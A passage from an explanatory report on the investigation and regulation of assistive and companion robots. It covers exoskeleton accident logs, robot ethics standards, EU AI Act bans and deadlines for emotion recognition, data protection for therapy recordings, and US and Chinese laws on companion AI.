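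*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a case. In the simulation, a warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton has a scuffle with a colleague, who falls. The wearer then carries on alone against his manager's advice, and a box drops on his face. The lessons about records also apply to socially assistive robots, although an exoskeleton isn't one.

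The investigators couldn't establish whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault had kept the muscle sensor readings out of it. They were much more confident about the box, because every value in the log had dropped to zero, from which they correctly inferred a loss of power. But a broken recorder could also have produced the zeros, so the team now recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working. An ethical module needs the same kind of entry, because if the Parkinson's mediator logs no violations for an hour, the session may have gone well or the microphone may have failed.

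The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and wished they had read it before interviewing the witnesses. But they saw a danger in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

### Standards

Following a standard is usually voluntary, although contracts and laws can refer to one. BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, was probably the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, the 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy, and advises designers on how to reduce each one and check that the measure works. A 2023 edition has replaced it. *RoboTed* (2020) applies this kind of ethical risk assessment to an imaginary smart teddy bear.

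IEEE 7001-2021 sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for groups including users, certifiers and accident investigators. At one level for users, the robot must explain what it has just done. At the next, it must answer questions such as what it would do if the user fell, which is the kind of answer Winfield wants residents to get.

ISO 13482 covers physical safety. The 2014 edition applies to personal care robots but not to toys or medical robots. A second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft in the approval phase. It has a wider scope but also excludes medical applications, so a robot sold as a treatment for autism falls outside both editions.

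### One robot in three places

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of any AI system that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion recognition here means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

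The EU has postponed most of the other duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems. The amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emotion recognition, start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I start on 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* lists toys and medical devices among these products.

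Suppose that a company makes one robot that reads an autistic child's face and voice to judge whether she is upset.

| | In a clinic | In a school | As a toy at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on reading emotions | doesn't cover the child | applies, unless the purpose is medical or safety | doesn't apply |
| Product law | medical devices, if sold for treatment | medical devices, if sold for treatment | toys |
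| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | from 2 December 2027 | the same, if the use is lawful | from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties as a product | from 2 August 2028, if an outside body must assess it | the same, if it is a medical device | from 2 August 2028, if an outside body must assess it |

A clinic is also the therapist's workplace, so the robot may be breaking the ban on emotion recognition at work if its camera analyses her face as well as the child's. The engineers should make sure that it analyses only the child.

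In a school, whether the exception applies depends on the robot's purpose. There is a good case for applying it to a certified medical device that a therapist uses to treat a particular pupil, but none for applying it to the same robot when it reports which pupils in a classroom look bored. A teacher's use of the robot to "support wellbeing" is probably closer to the second case, because a general wish to help isn't a medical reason.

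The ban on exploiting vulnerability still applies at home. A toy that keeps a child from sleeping by looking sad whenever she wants to stop playing could well break it. But the duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions falls on professional users, so it doesn't apply to a parent at home. The manufacturer only has to make clear that the child is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

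Under the Medical Device Regulation, whether a robot is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states, and software that informs treatment decisions normally needs clinical evidence and assessment by an outside body. A new toy regulation, which applies from August 2030, extends safety requirements to children's mental health. The new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires makers to consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine. This requirement is unusual in a machinery law, and useful for robots that are neither toys nor medical devices.

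### Recordings of therapy

A video of a therapy session reveals information about a child's health, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. A clinic needs a specific legal ground to process this information, such as providing care or the parents' explicit consent. The clinic must also collect only the data it needs and delete them when it no longer needs them. Parents' consent to treatment does not include consent for a company to train its software on their child's data.

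These duties conflict with the purpose of the black box, since investigators would like as much video as possible. The AI Act increases the conflict because it generally requires providers and professional users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, far longer than the few minutes of data kept by a recorder that continually overwrites itself.

One solution is for the robot to keep its decisions and reasons for six months, but raw sound and video for only a few minutes unless someone reports an incident and saves the recordings. An investigator could then see, for example, that the robot repeated a prompt because it classified the child as engaged. She could check whether the child really was engaged only if someone had saved the video in time, so staff and parents need an easy way to save it.

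### Companion laws in the United States and China

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. It applies whether or not the system has a body, and appears to cover ElliQ, which asks its owner how she slept and later asks about her sore back. Operators must have a way to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer users to a crisis service. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use.

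California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. It exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to stir the user's emotions, so a companion robot would have trouble qualifying.

China has rules for human-like AI services that interact with people emotionally. The December 2025 draft went further than the American laws. It would have required a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide, and required providers to help older users name an emergency contact.

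All these rules focus on crises and on being honest with users that they are dealing with a machine. They would do little for a woman who knows her robot is a machine but has stopped seeing her friends.

### Where an ethical module helps

A module can carry out some of these duties directly. It can detect a threat of self-harm and call someone, give the reminder every three hours, block an attempt to keep a child playing, and stop when a therapist intervenes. A rule-based module can also log which rule it applied, making the record far more useful to an investigator.

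An ethical control module can't provide clinical evidence, a certificate or a parent's consent, and it can't make a banned use lawful, however well it performs. A company that has proved its module's decisions correct still has to show that the treatment works and that the robot is safe.

In a school, a governor that monitors a pupil's face for distress so that the robot can stop in time may itself create a legal problem, because it is reading emotions in education. The company could argue that the monitoring is for safety, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument for everyday upsets. A "stop" card and a rule that ends the activity after two spoken refusals would protect the child without reading her face, and would be much easier to verify.
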